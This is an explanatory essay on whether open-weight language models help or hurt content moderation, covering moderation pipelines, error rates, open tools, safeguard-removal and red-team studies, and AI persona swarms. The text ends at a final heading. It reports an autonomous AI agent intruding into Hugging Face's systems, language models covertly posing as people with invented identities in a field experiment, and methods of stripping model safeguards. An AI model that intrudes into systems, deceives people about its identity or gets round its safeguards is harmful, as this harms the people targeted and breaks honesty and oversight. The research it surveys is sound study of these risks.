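# Do Open-Weight Language Models Strengthen or Weaken Online Content Moderation?

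## How platforms moderate text, and what open weights change

Content moderation means deciding which user posts break a platform's rules and whether to remove, label, limit or allow them. Any service that lets strangers publish text has to do some of it, and software has helped for many years. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) trace this automation from spam filters and keyword blacklists to the AI systems that Facebook described in 2017. They write that platforms turned to automation during the 2020 pandemic, when they suddenly had fewer human moderators and busier users, and kept using it afterwards.

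Large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language) are the newest addition to text moderation. Closed models can be used only through their maker's service. Open-weight models have published weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it. Both kinds can help platforms check posts and help spammers and harassers write them. People disagree about whether platforms or those who abuse them gain more when weights are published, and much of the disagreement depends on the details of how moderation works.

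### One post, from rules to appeal

Suppose one person insults another in a reply on Bluesky, a social network with about 41 million users at the end of 2025. The company wrote its rules beforehand. In its transparency report for 2025, Bluesky (2026) counts 16 policies and 39 reasons that users can choose from when reporting something. The insult can reach moderators through a user report or an automated flag. That year, users made 9.97 million reports, and automated systems flagged 2.54 million possible violations.

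An automatic check often returns a score, and the platform chooses a threshold above which some action follows. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that publishes free moderation software, gives an example in *Signals*, a documentation page for its program Coop. A hate-speech check gives a post 0.85, and the software blocks it because the platform's threshold is 0.8. Platforms can also set more than one threshold. *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate-speech checks that send a post to a human reviewer at a lower level of confidence and remove it automatically only at a very high one. Similarly, Bluesky may act at once on a high-confidence signal, but people review weaker ones before it enforces anything.

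According to ROOST, a reviewer who opens the insulting reply in Coop sees its text, its author's history and reputation scores, the scores from any checks the platform has connected, and any related reports or appeals. The reviewer then chooses an action, which may be something other than removal. In 2025, Bluesky's moderators manually applied a "rude" label to posts about 295,000 times. The label lets each reader decide whether to see such posts. Takedowns under the same policy totaled about 32,000.

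Bluesky mostly uses automation for images, spam networks and bots. The company argues that harassment and hate speech need judgment "that automation cannot provide", but it has made an exception where mistakes do little harm. In October 2025 it began detecting toxic, spammy or bad-faith replies and hiding them behind an extra click, where people can still read them. Daily reports of anti-social behaviour then fell by about 79%. This is a before-and-after comparison, and people may report less simply because they see less, though the change was meant to show them fewer such replies.

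The last step is the appeal. Some 267,500 Bluesky users filed at least one in 2025, and a person reviewed every appeal. The same steps exist on much smaller platforms. Discourse, which makes forum software, received 2,216 flags from users and 1,648 from automation on its own support forum in 2025 (Discourse, 2026). Moderators checked each flag by hand within an hour. They received two appeals that year and upheld neither.

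### What the automatic check can be

The simplest check is a keyword list. On the chat service Discord, a community can list forbidden words, and Discord blocks any message containing one before it is posted, according to its *Auto Moderation* page. The method is fast, needs little computing power, and makes it easy to see why a message was blocked. But it can't distinguish a slur from a complaint that quotes the slur.

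A fixed-category classifier sorts posts into categories of harm set during training. OpenAI's Moderation API, for example, takes a post from a platform and returns a score for each harm on a preset list. The makers of such a classifier train it on thousands of examples labeled under some policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from the examples. A platform therefore needs to have the classifier retrained when its rules change, and has to accept a mismatch if its rules differ from the maker's.

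A policy-reading model receives the platform's written rules with each post and judges the post by them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released with open weights in October 2025, works this way. A gaming forum could write a paragraph about which posts on cheating it forbids, send it with each post, and get back a verdict and the reasoning that led to it. To change the rule, the forum would edit the paragraph. Some policy-reading models, known as decision models, skip the reasoning and return scores for preset answers in one pass. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on every post. Internally, OpenAI uses a cascade, in which small classifiers pick out the posts that deserve a look and a larger reasoning model examines them.

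Reddit is moving from the oldest moderation method, the word and pattern matching done by its Automod tool, to the newest, language models. In its new Rules Hub, a language model decides whether a post violates the intent of a community's rule, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Volunteer moderators choose whether violations go to their queue, are filtered or are removed immediately, and they can test a rule on old posts before switching it on. More than 700 communities had tested the system by August 2026, but Reddit said it was not yet ready to replace existing tools in larger or more complicated communities.

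Some moderation systems built on language models read a written policy, while others have fixed categories. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven systems built on language models, and several have fixed categories, including OpenAI's moderation service, which is built on GPT-4o. Either kind can be open or closed. For example, WildGuard has fixed categories and open weights, while STAND-Guard reads policies but its makers have not released it. Eight of the eleven have open weights, but the researchers chose which systems to compare, so this is weak evidence of what platforms run.

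### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts in a week and 50 of them break its rules. An automatic check flags 135 posts. The numbers are made up for the arithmetic:

| | Breaks the rules | Acceptable | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Left alone | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- Prevalence is the share of all posts that break the rules: 50 / 1,000 = 5%.
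- Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of rule-breaking posts that the check flags: 40 / 50 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of acceptable posts that it leaves alone: 855 / 950 = 90%. The remaining 10% is the false positive rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break the rules: 40 / 135, or about 30%.

Suppose 5% of posts break the rules, and a check catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of acceptable posts. About 70% of the posts it flags will be acceptable, because there are so many more acceptable posts to begin with. That share grows as violations become rarer.

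Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 895 / 1,000, or 89.5%. A program that flags nothing would score higher, at 95%. Kayyali warns that a platform could tell a lawmaker its classifier is "99% accurate" and mean any one of these measures.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. If the forum raises it, the check might flag only 30 of the 50 bad posts and 19 of the 950 acceptable ones. Sensitivity drops to 60%, specificity rises to 98%, and precision doubles to about 61%. Mark Zuckerberg announced a change of this kind in January 2025, when he said Meta would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content". Which setting is better depends on how the forum weighs the two kinds of mistake. With the lower threshold, 95 people have an acceptable post flagged, and a reviewer may have to spend time clearing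 them. With the higher one, 20 bad posts stay up instead of 10, and the people they target may read them.

The table also depends on knowing which 50 posts are bad. In practice, people label the posts, and they disagree. Bluesky filed 1.86 million of its 1.99 million harassment reports in a catch-all class, partly because it was carrying over an older category and partly because much of what users report is rude without clearly breaking a rule.

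### What changes when the weights are public

The difference between a closed service and an open-weight model is mostly a difference in who controls it after release.

| | Closed service | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can run it | The maker, on servers it controls | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Who can alter it | The maker, and customers as far as it allows | Anyone |
| Who can inspect it | The maker; outsiders see mainly its answers | Anyone can study the weights, though often not the training data |
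| Who can log its use | The maker | Whoever runs that copy |
| Who can refuse a request or ban a user | The maker | Whoever runs that copy |
| Who can withdraw it | The maker | Nobody, once copies are in circulation |

Each row affects both platforms and harassers. OpenAI does not offer gpt-oss-safeguard through its own service, so a platform runs the model on infrastructure it controls and need not send its users' posts to an outside company. A supplier also cannot switch the check off, as will happen to users of Perspective API, a closed scoring service that shuts down after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. For a harasser, the same rows mean that no company keeps a log of their use or can close their account.

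Developers train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, those safeguards are much easier to remove than a closed model's, and a release is irreversible. Sites where people download models, such as Hugging Face, can take one down, which stops many casual users but not a determined one who finds another copy. Closed models are vulnerable too, as attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, according to the same report. But the maker of a closed model can watch for this and send a fix to everyone at once.

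The quality gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

### Open weights and open-source software

People often call open-weight models "open source", which is misleading because most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. The term also causes a confusion that matters more for moderation, because a great deal of moderation software is open source but is not a model.

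ROOST's catalogue separates moderation tools from the models that assess text. Osprey is a rules engine that applies a platform's "if this, then that" instructions to events as they arrive. Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use it. Coop manages the queues in which people review flagged posts. Neither tool can assess on its own whether a sentence is hateful. They need a separate check for that, and ROOST runs another project to distribute open models that can provide one.

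Platforms can combine open or closed moderation software with open or closed models. ROOST's *User Guide* lists Coop's built-in connections to outside services from OpenAI, Google and the moderation company Zentropi. A volunteer forum could therefore run open-source moderation software and still send each post to OpenAI's closed classifier. A large company could instead use an open-weight model inside private software. When a platform reports that open tools improved its moderation, it may mean open-source software, such as a better review queue, which is no evidence about the effect of published weights.

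### Why one model can judge a post or write one

A language model generates text by continuing the text it receives. If that text contains a set of rules, a post, and the question of whether the post breaks the rules, the model continues with a verdict. If it is asked for fifty angry replies to a journalist, it writes them unless its training leads it to refuse. The same training on the same text teaches it both to recognise an insult in context and to write one.

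Some moderation models are built from general open-weight models. Gpt-oss-safeguard is a version of gpt-oss trained further to judge content. Chakrabarti and colleagues started from Google's Gemma 2, and Llama Guard 4 was developed from Llama 4 Scout. Someone who wants to write spam would have little reason to use the moderation model when the general model it came from is also free to download. Publishing a capable general model therefore gives moderators a base for building a classifier, but it also gives the people they moderate a writing tool.

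One position is that open weights strengthen moderation, because any platform, even one with no safety budget, can run a capable moderation model under its own rules, examine it and keep it. A second is that they weaken moderation, because they give abusers a writing tool that nobody can monitor, restrict or recall. A third is that openness itself changes little, because it adds little to what moderators and abusers can already do with closed models and older tools.

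## The case that open-weight models strengthen moderation

In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a startup whose software scanned other companies' services for spam, harassment and similar abuse. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) reports that Twitter cut off Smyte's customers thirty minutes after announcing the purchase. Discord, one of those customers, had to build moderation systems from scratch. Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer, said that Snap, Reddit and others had each already built the same systems, and asked why companies couldn't share a common set.

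Discord later helped found ROOST, which launched in Paris in February 2025. In *Launching ROOST*, François puts the initial funding at $28 million, from Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox and several foundations. ROOST later gave a figure of $28.5 million, including in-kind contributions. ROOST planned to offer free safety tools to services of any size, with child safety among its first priorities. Bluesky, a launch partner, said that matching the established companies takes "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars". ROOST doesn't write content rules, so each platform must supply its own.

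Supporters often compare open moderation tools with computer security, where free tools such as OpenSSL replaced software that each company had written for itself. Attackers could read the code, but so could anyone who wanted to fix it. The comparison fits ROOST's review software better than it fits models. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line of code, but nobody can find out why a model misjudged sarcasm by reading its billions of weights. Correcting that kind of error usually takes more training or a reworded policy.

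The people making the case for open models also know each other well. Dave Willner, who co-founded the classification company Zentropi, used to run trust and safety at OpenAI, and François thanks him for guidance that helped create ROOST. OpenAI funds ROOST and worked with it for months on gpt-oss-safeguard. Hugging Face, another partner, hosts the model for download. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence by itself, so each argument has to be judged separately.

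### A platform can enforce its own rules

"The developer always decides what policy to use," OpenAI wrote of gpt-oss-safeguard. The plugin that connected Discourse forums to Perspective API, Google's free toxicity scorer, shows why this appeals to moderators. An administrator could choose between a standard and a "severe" scorer and adjust the thresholds. According to Discourse, the standard scorer at its default settings would flag a friendly "I love you" with a swear word in the middle. A forum whose members swear affectionately could raise the threshold, but it would then miss some real insults, and it had no way to instruct the scorer to distinguish between the two.

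With a model that reads the policy, the forum can write the difference into the policy. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, describes building a check for requests that an AI image tool undress a real person. He spent about half an hour on a first draft and another half hour on edge cases, and the check worked well on the examples he had collected from X. He had not tried it on a second set of examples, where he expected it to do somewhat worse. But moderators can now close a gap by rewording the policy, whereas relabeling the training data used to take weeks or months.

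Closed models can read policies too, which weakens this argument for open weights. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, the in-house tool on which it based gpt-oss-safeguard, does this, and any platform can put its rules in a prompt to a general closed model. Willner responds that even the strongest general models tend to classify posts in line with their own safety training, while Zentropi trained its open-weight model, CoPE, to follow the text it is given. If he is right, CoPE's advantage comes from its training, which a closed company could copy. The narrower benefit of publishing the weights is that once a platform has them, the maker can't control which policies the platform uses them to apply.

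It also isn't clear how faithfully the models follow a policy. Willner concedes that people must be able to reasonably agree on a rule, and that "this feels creepy" may not qualify. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) warn builders about models that ignore a community's policies. The nonprofit ROOST invited moderators to bring a section of their rules and a few test posts to its October workshop, *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026), and to see where several open models disagreed with them or with one another.

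### Posts can stay on the platform's servers

A forum gives up little privacy by sending public posts to a closed service, since anyone can already read them. But the Perspective plugin also had an option to check private messages and closed categories, and a forum that switched it on was sending that text to Google. A downloaded model can do the same job without the text leaving the forum's servers.

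An open-weight model keeps messages from outside companies only if the forum runs it on its own hardware. A forum that rents one from a hosting company still sends its posts out, and many forums have nobody who can run a model. Smaller models are more feasible. CoPE has 9 billion parameters and, by Willner's account, judges a post in under 200 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card. Self-hosting also doesn't hide messages from the platform's own staff. When the plugin flagged a private message, the forum's moderators received its content, and a local model would presumably be set up the same way.

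### A platform can tune the model to one community

Tuning changes a model's weights through further training on, say, a forum's past decisions, whereas editing a policy changes only the model's instructions. The licence on gpt-oss-safeguard allows tuning, and Zentropi has published its training method so that others can build similar models. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) argues that communities should be able to adapt safety technology to their own "needs, languages and values".

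Tuning needs examples, though, and small communities don't have the tens of thousands used to train the classifiers that can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. Discourse's support forum received 3,864 flags of all kinds in 2025. At that rate, it would need more than two years to collect ten thousand moderator decisions, and some of the early ones would by then reflect old rules. So the argument is strongest for mid-sized platforms, which have plenty of past decisions but no AI lab of their own.

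Small forums will mostly adapt a model by giving it instructions, which also works with closed models. When users of the Perspective plugin asked about alternatives, Discourse staff recommended a feature that lets a forum instruct a general language model, and praised its flexibility for "the specificities of each community". One user in that discussion had tried the feature with Google's closed Gemini Flash.

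### Outsiders can inspect the model

ROOST argues that safety should not be "a black box or a luxury reserved for tech giants". Publishing weights lets researchers run the same model a platform uses, as often as they like, and be sure it hasn't changed between runs.

Users of Perspective API had no such assurance. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that made it, retrained the model without publishing a log of changes or letting anyone stay on an earlier version. When one team rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing language models, about 10,000 items changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number of items labeled toxic fell by 49%, though the text was the same. The rescoring also reordered the 37 models in a well-known toxicity ranking. If a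 researcher found that a forum had become more civil over several years, the change could have come from an update to the model.

Open weights would have solved this problem, but not all the problems that Hartmann and colleagues list. For instance, researchers could show that Perspective flagged African-American English too often, but they couldn't find out why because Jigsaw had not documented who labeled the training comments. The weights don't contain that information, so Hartmann and colleagues also want training data and labeling instructions published. They add that with policy-reading models such as Llama Guard, the prompt defines harm, and people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models.

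ROOST counts gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning as another kind of transparency. The reasoning should help moderators notice when the model has misread a rule. It is less reliable as an explanation of the verdict, because a model can give a plausible reason that isn't the real one.

Another worry is that abusers will inspect the published tools. ROOST's *Open by Design* replies that its published code handles detection, labeling and routing but doesn't reveal the signals a particular platform looks for. That is a fair answer for a rules engine, but it doesn't cover a published classifier, because an abuser can test a message on it before posting.

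### Nobody can withdraw the model

ROOST's boldest claim for gpt-oss-safeguard, made in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, is that the model "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". Perspective API is the natural test of this claim, because Google is withdrawing it even though it was free, well liked and widely used.

Jigsaw launched the service in 2017, after research with Wikimedia. A site sent it a short text and received a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defined toxicity as rude or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. Each site decided how to use the score. On Discourse, for example, a forum could ask authors whether they wanted to post a comment that scored above 0.85, and send anything above 0.9 to moderators. The service returned a score in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages.

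The New York Times, Vox Media and the commenting company OpenWeb built Jigsaw's Perspective API into their comment systems. In an interview with Tech Brew (2023), Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman also named Reddit as a user, and said that developers had begun using the service to protect their generative models. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw reported that in a controlled study with the newspaper publisher McClatchy, 40% of users changed a comment after seeing a warning from Perspective.

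The closing notice from Perspective API says that AI has advanced and "there is now less demand for a standalone tool". Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas in February 2026, and the service runs until December 31. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool, except to note that various tools took inspiration from Perspective. Perspective's users got at least ten months' warning, much more than Smyte's customers got.

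Some forum operators learned of the shutdown by chance. One noticed the announcement while switching off the plugin and posted it to the Discourse support forum. Another had earlier written that Gemini Flash 2.0 was no longer good enough for their community, which left Perspective as their only toxicity tool. A staff member said the company was contacting customers and moving them to Workflows, an automation builder that Discourse (2026) announced in September. Workflows uses a decision model for scoring, and the staff member described these models as very cheap and included with every hosting plan. But according to Discourse's *A preview of the new Workflows feature*, the builder is only for Business and Enterprise customers whose forums Discourse hosts. A volunteer who runs a forum on a private server would have to find and connect a model themselves. Customers who move to Workflows are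 replacing one hosted service with another, so the shutdown has not obviously led them to run their own models.

From January nobody will be able to recompute or check the Perspective scores used in past research, even with a replacement tool. Of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 50 used Perspective to measure online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models and 29 to filter their training data. To preserve what it could, the team has published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. It advises new projects to use open-weight models with clear version numbers, and asks Jigsaw to release Perspective's own models.

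If Jigsaw released its model's weights, a forum with a copy could score posts on January 1, 2027 exactly as it had the day before, which a closed service can't offer. The scores would then slowly get worse, because people invent new slurs and coded insults, which is why Jigsaw had to keep retraining. Detoxify, an open model trained on comments that Jigsaw published, lacks that upkeep. It will still exist next year, but it covers seven languages and, according to its documentation, marks profanity as toxic whatever the author meant. Neither OpenAI nor anyone else has to publish a successor to gpt-oss-safeguard, and Hartmann and colleagues know of no durable way to fund such maintenance.

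In July 2025, ROOST bought the technology of Cove, a moderation startup, so that the product could outlast the company. Cove had built it as a hosted service that customers couldn't run themselves, and ROOST needed several months to turn it into Coop. Coop is software, not a model, but open-weight models probably also need someone to keep them running after their files are public.

### Closed services may refuse the text

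Moderators review threats, slurs and sexual harassment, which developers train general assistants to avoid. A closed model may decline to discuss a threat that a moderator needs it to judge, or the provider's filter may block the request before it reaches the model.

The best-known example of such a lockout comes from another field, cybersecurity. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and the company wanted to use language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried leading models through commercial services, but its requests were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. It finished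 the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside its systems.

The Hugging Face episode is an imperfect analogy for moderation. Hugging Face was submitting working attack code in bulk, which American developers guard against with special care. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had protections designed to block cyber work, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed such questions to an older model. An insult in a forum reply wouldn't trigger those safeguards, and some closed services, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, are designed to receive abusive text. The episode shows that a provider's safeguards can shut out a defender, but not how often they shut out a moderator.

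Closed providers can also make exceptions. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue concluded that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". His company was more cautious in its disclosure, where it called the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an emergency.

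That advice seems sound for moderators too, particularly those at small forums, who can't expect a provider to make an exception for them within a week. A downloaded model may also refuse to process a post, but the forum can then try another one, or a model made for moderation, without asking permission.

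## The case that open-weight models weaken moderation

The freedom to try another model without asking permission is also useful to harassers, who can run an open-weight model beyond the reach of any company's logs and bans. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such models "can be modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly". They don't oppose openness, which they credit with enabling more research and decentralizing power, and one of the paper's 22 authors works at Hugging Face.

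Other researchers add that an abuser can tune a downloaded model to sound like members of a particular community and run many copies at once, each posing as a different person. Moderators would then face more abuse, from accounts that are harder to tell from real members. There is strong evidence that people can remove a model's safeguards, but much weaker evidence that this harms forums, at least for text.

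### Removing the safeguards

Safeguard removal means altering an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. In *TamperBench*, a study led from the University of Waterloo and the AI security nonprofit FAR.AI, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 open-weight models withstand nine kinds of tampering. They ran 40 trials of each kind on each model and kept the trial that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general-knowledge test by more than a tenth. Without that limit, some models agreed to harmful requests but lost most of their ability to answer anything well. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

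All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the worst tampering. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One of them, a Mistral model, already scored 0.64 before any tampering. Even harmless further training, such as a company might do to adapt a model to its business, weakened the safeguards somewhat.

Five of the 21 models were versions of one Llama model that earlier researchers had hardened against tampering. Most of the hardening made little difference. One method lowered the worst score by 0.12, but that version got only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original.

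The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, which announced the results in August 2026, warned of mass disinformation and email scams. The 21 models it calls "leading" are all fairly small, with no more than 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller test on two bigger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which scored 0.88 and 0.93, so size doesn't seem to protect a model. A more important limitation for moderators is that the score measures compliance with harmful requests in general, not how well an altered model writes the kind of abusive post a forum receives.

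Most harassers wouldn't need to remove any safeguards, because others have already published altered models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites Sokhansanj's 2025 count of 8,608 such models on Hugging Face. These models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The most prolific 5% of publishers had produced 60% of the models. A hosting site could therefore make them much harder to find by acting against a small share of accounts, though it couldn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

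Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make tampering burdensome. Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. They report that this has had some success with technical subjects such as the biology of dangerous pathogens, but that it doesn't seem to give lasting protection against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. That is a poor result for moderators, because a model needs no specialist knowledge to insult someone.

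### No monitoring and no recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it couldn't have replaced the copies already in use. ROOST praises this same property in gpt-oss-safeguard. Nobody can take an open-weight model away from a forum that uses it, or from someone who wants to harass the forum's members.

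Closed providers can log use, ban people, and check who their customers are. Developers who publish weights can release a filter with them, but whoever runs the model can switch it off. How much protection is lost depends on how well the provider's checks work. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) points out that political actors increasingly hire outside firms to run campaigns, and that some of these look like ordinary marketing companies, which would probably get access to a restricted model anyway. If so, provider bans mainly stop amateurs. Those bans may still help small forums, which are probably more likely to have trouble with amateurs than with hired propaganda firms.

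### What the models write on request

Several groups have tested models by playing the attacker, which researchers call red-teaming. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026), in *Beyond Spam Bots*, did this for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research body in Riga. They sent adversarial prompts to eight models in automated loops and counted the percentage that drew out text in three categories:

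| Model | Weights | Misinformation | Harmful content | Toxic language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | Closed | 5.75% | 0% | 0.91% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 17% | 0.25% | 14.77% |
| Grok-4-Fast | Closed | 34.25% | 3.75% | 7.73% |
| Mistral-Medium | Closed | 47.25% | 11.78% | 10.91% |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 60.75% | 0.5% | 13.63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 71.25% | 3.5% | 20.91% |
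| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 74.25% | 30.5% | 4.56% |
| An open model with safeguards removed | Open | 80% | 74.5% | 10% |

The misinformation scores only partly support the case against open weights. The two most compliant models are open, but Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks just behind them and ahead of Qwen3. Gemini also produced toxic language about twice as often as the model without safeguards. How strictly a developer trains a model seems to matter at least as much as whether it publishes the weights.

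The harmful-content column is better evidence. It includes hate speech, which the model without safeguards produced for 70% of the relevant prompts, DeepSeek-R1 for 28%, and Claude and GPT-5 for none. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia don't give results for the same model before its safeguards were removed, so the table can't show how much of the 70% resulted from the removal. They also recommend that Western defence and intelligence agencies use such models for their own influence work.

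*The Safety Divide*, from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), focuses on antisemitism, which the American organisation was founded to fight. ADL researchers sent ten prompts to each of 17 open models, ten times each, for 1,700 responses. A request for Holocaust denial produced harmful content 14% of the time, and no model refused a prompt about an old antisemitic conspiracy theory. The ADL combined refusals, evasions and harmful content into a score out of 100. Google's Gemma-3 scored lowest, at 57, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, at 84, leaving aside OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which refused almost everything.

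The ADL tested two closed models for comparison. GPT-4o scored 94, better than Phi-4, but the newer GPT-5 scored 75, and 26% of its responses contained harmful content. The ADL suggests that GPT-5 may be giving careful partial answers where GPT-4o refused. The scoring software looked for words such as "racist" and "kill", so an answer that explained why a stereotype is racist could count against a model. People reviewed some of the results, and the ADL calls the study exploratory.

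In *Guardrail Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Language Models*, presented at the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences in 2026, Münker and Sartori used adversarial prompts to get 100 samples of antisemitic text from each of seven open models. These samples look more like what a moderator would see. A classifier trained on tweets scored them for hate from 0 to 1. Gemma 2 27B averaged 0.691, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.377, and the other five ranged from 0.162 to 0.289. Münker and Sartori conclude that three of the seven models consistently produce harmful content, but it isn't clear where they drew that line, since only one average is above 0.5. They tested no closed models.

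A close reading of the samples is more informative than the averages. Llama 3.1 70B could write in the style of a scholar, citing known Holocaust deniers as authorities, or in slang with hashtags that real deniers use. A forum's keyword list might catch the hashtags, but the scholarly version would need a better check.

*How Far Will They Go?* (Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues, 2026) asked 31 open models to write posts expressing 90 political opinions, nine on each of ten topics, ranging from far left to far right. Each model had to write ten posts of at most 280 characters for each opinion, or 900 in total. Another model scored each post from 0 to 9 for how well it matched the opinion, with 0 for a refusal. Each model's overall result is its average score divided by 9, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

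With a plain request, the average across models was 0.853, so tricking them was mostly unnecessary. Ruiz and colleagues also tried seven other ways of making the request. The best raised the average to 0.936, but four lowered it, and what worked on one model often failed on another. Nearly all the models expressed left-leaning opinions more faithfully than right-leaning ones, and on immigration and LGBTQ rights many wrote weak right-leaning posts or refused.

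Smaller models were often more compliant. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 0.93 with 2 billion parameters and 0.62 with 27 billion, so an operator with a modest computer may get fewer refusals than one with an expensive server.

The study by Ruiz and colleagues is good evidence that people can make these models argue for almost any position. It is weaker evidence about abuse, because five of the nine positions on each topic are mainstream, and posts expressing them would break few forums' rules. The people who labeled 210 sample posts by hand agreed with one another only moderately, so small differences between models mean little. Ruiz and colleagues left out closed models, as Münker and Sartori did, so neither study can show what open weights add.

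### One operator with many personas

Red-team tests evaluate one response at a time. A more ambitious argument is about many models run together, which Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) call malicious AI swarms in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (*Science*). Older networks of fake accounts repeated one script, so platforms could find them by looking for accounts that behaved suspiciously alike. In a swarm, each account would have its own personality, memory and posting habits. The accounts would coordinate out of sight, try out messages, and drop the ones that got little response. One operator could run thousands of accounts around the clock.

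Of the effects Schroeder and colleagues expect, two matter most to moderators. One is false agreement, in which a community comes to believe that most of its members hold a view because so many apparent members express it. The other is synthetic harassment, in which thousands of personas attack a journalist, politician or whistleblower and adapt to the target's responses. They fear that the target may withdraw from public life before anyone distinguishes the attack from real public anger.

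Moderation that judges each post separately would work poorly against coordinated harassment. Suppose 200 accounts each send a journalist one sarcastic reply. If a classifier scores every reply 0.5 and the platform's threshold for removal is 0.8, all 200 stay up. A human reviewer who saw only one of them would probably leave it up too.

The personas also need to fit in. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst's essay *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* describes swarms "mimicking local slang and tone" and building credibility over time. One way to mimic a community is to tune a model on its posts, as a researcher had done by 2022 with an open model and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. A small forum may need years to collect enough moderator decisions to train a classifier, but an imitator needs only the posts, which anyone can copy from a public forum.

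Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, showed that small models on ordinary hardware can write coherent political messages in the voice of assigned personas. The choice of persona affected the output more than the choice of model. When the personas had to answer counter-arguments, they held to their ideology more firmly and produced extreme content more often. Olejnik argues that this consistency can help platforms detect the personas, and that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into finding coordinated campaigns.

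A little evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the posts from a field experiment, since discontinued, in which language models covertly argued with people online. The models claimed professional authority, described traumas they had never had, and presented themselves as members of racial, religious or political groups. When the community found out, people objected most to these invented identities. However, researchers deliberately set up this deception, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often abusers do the same.

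Schroeder and colleagues give open weights only a small part in their argument, noting in one sentence that releases by companies such as Meta and DeepSeek make models easier to get. Most of what they describe would work with closed models too. A stronger link, which they don't spell out, is that a closed provider might notice one customer writing for a thousand personas, while nobody would notice this on a private server. Some of their proposed defences, such as watermarks in generated text, also depend on a model's maker controlling how it runs.

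Researchers also disagree about what counts as a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about Africa, proposes measuring how many personas a campaign has, how long they last, and how far they coordinate and adapt without human help. Without these measures, a few people pasting a chatbot's answers into fake accounts could count as a swarm.

### Does this make moderation harder?

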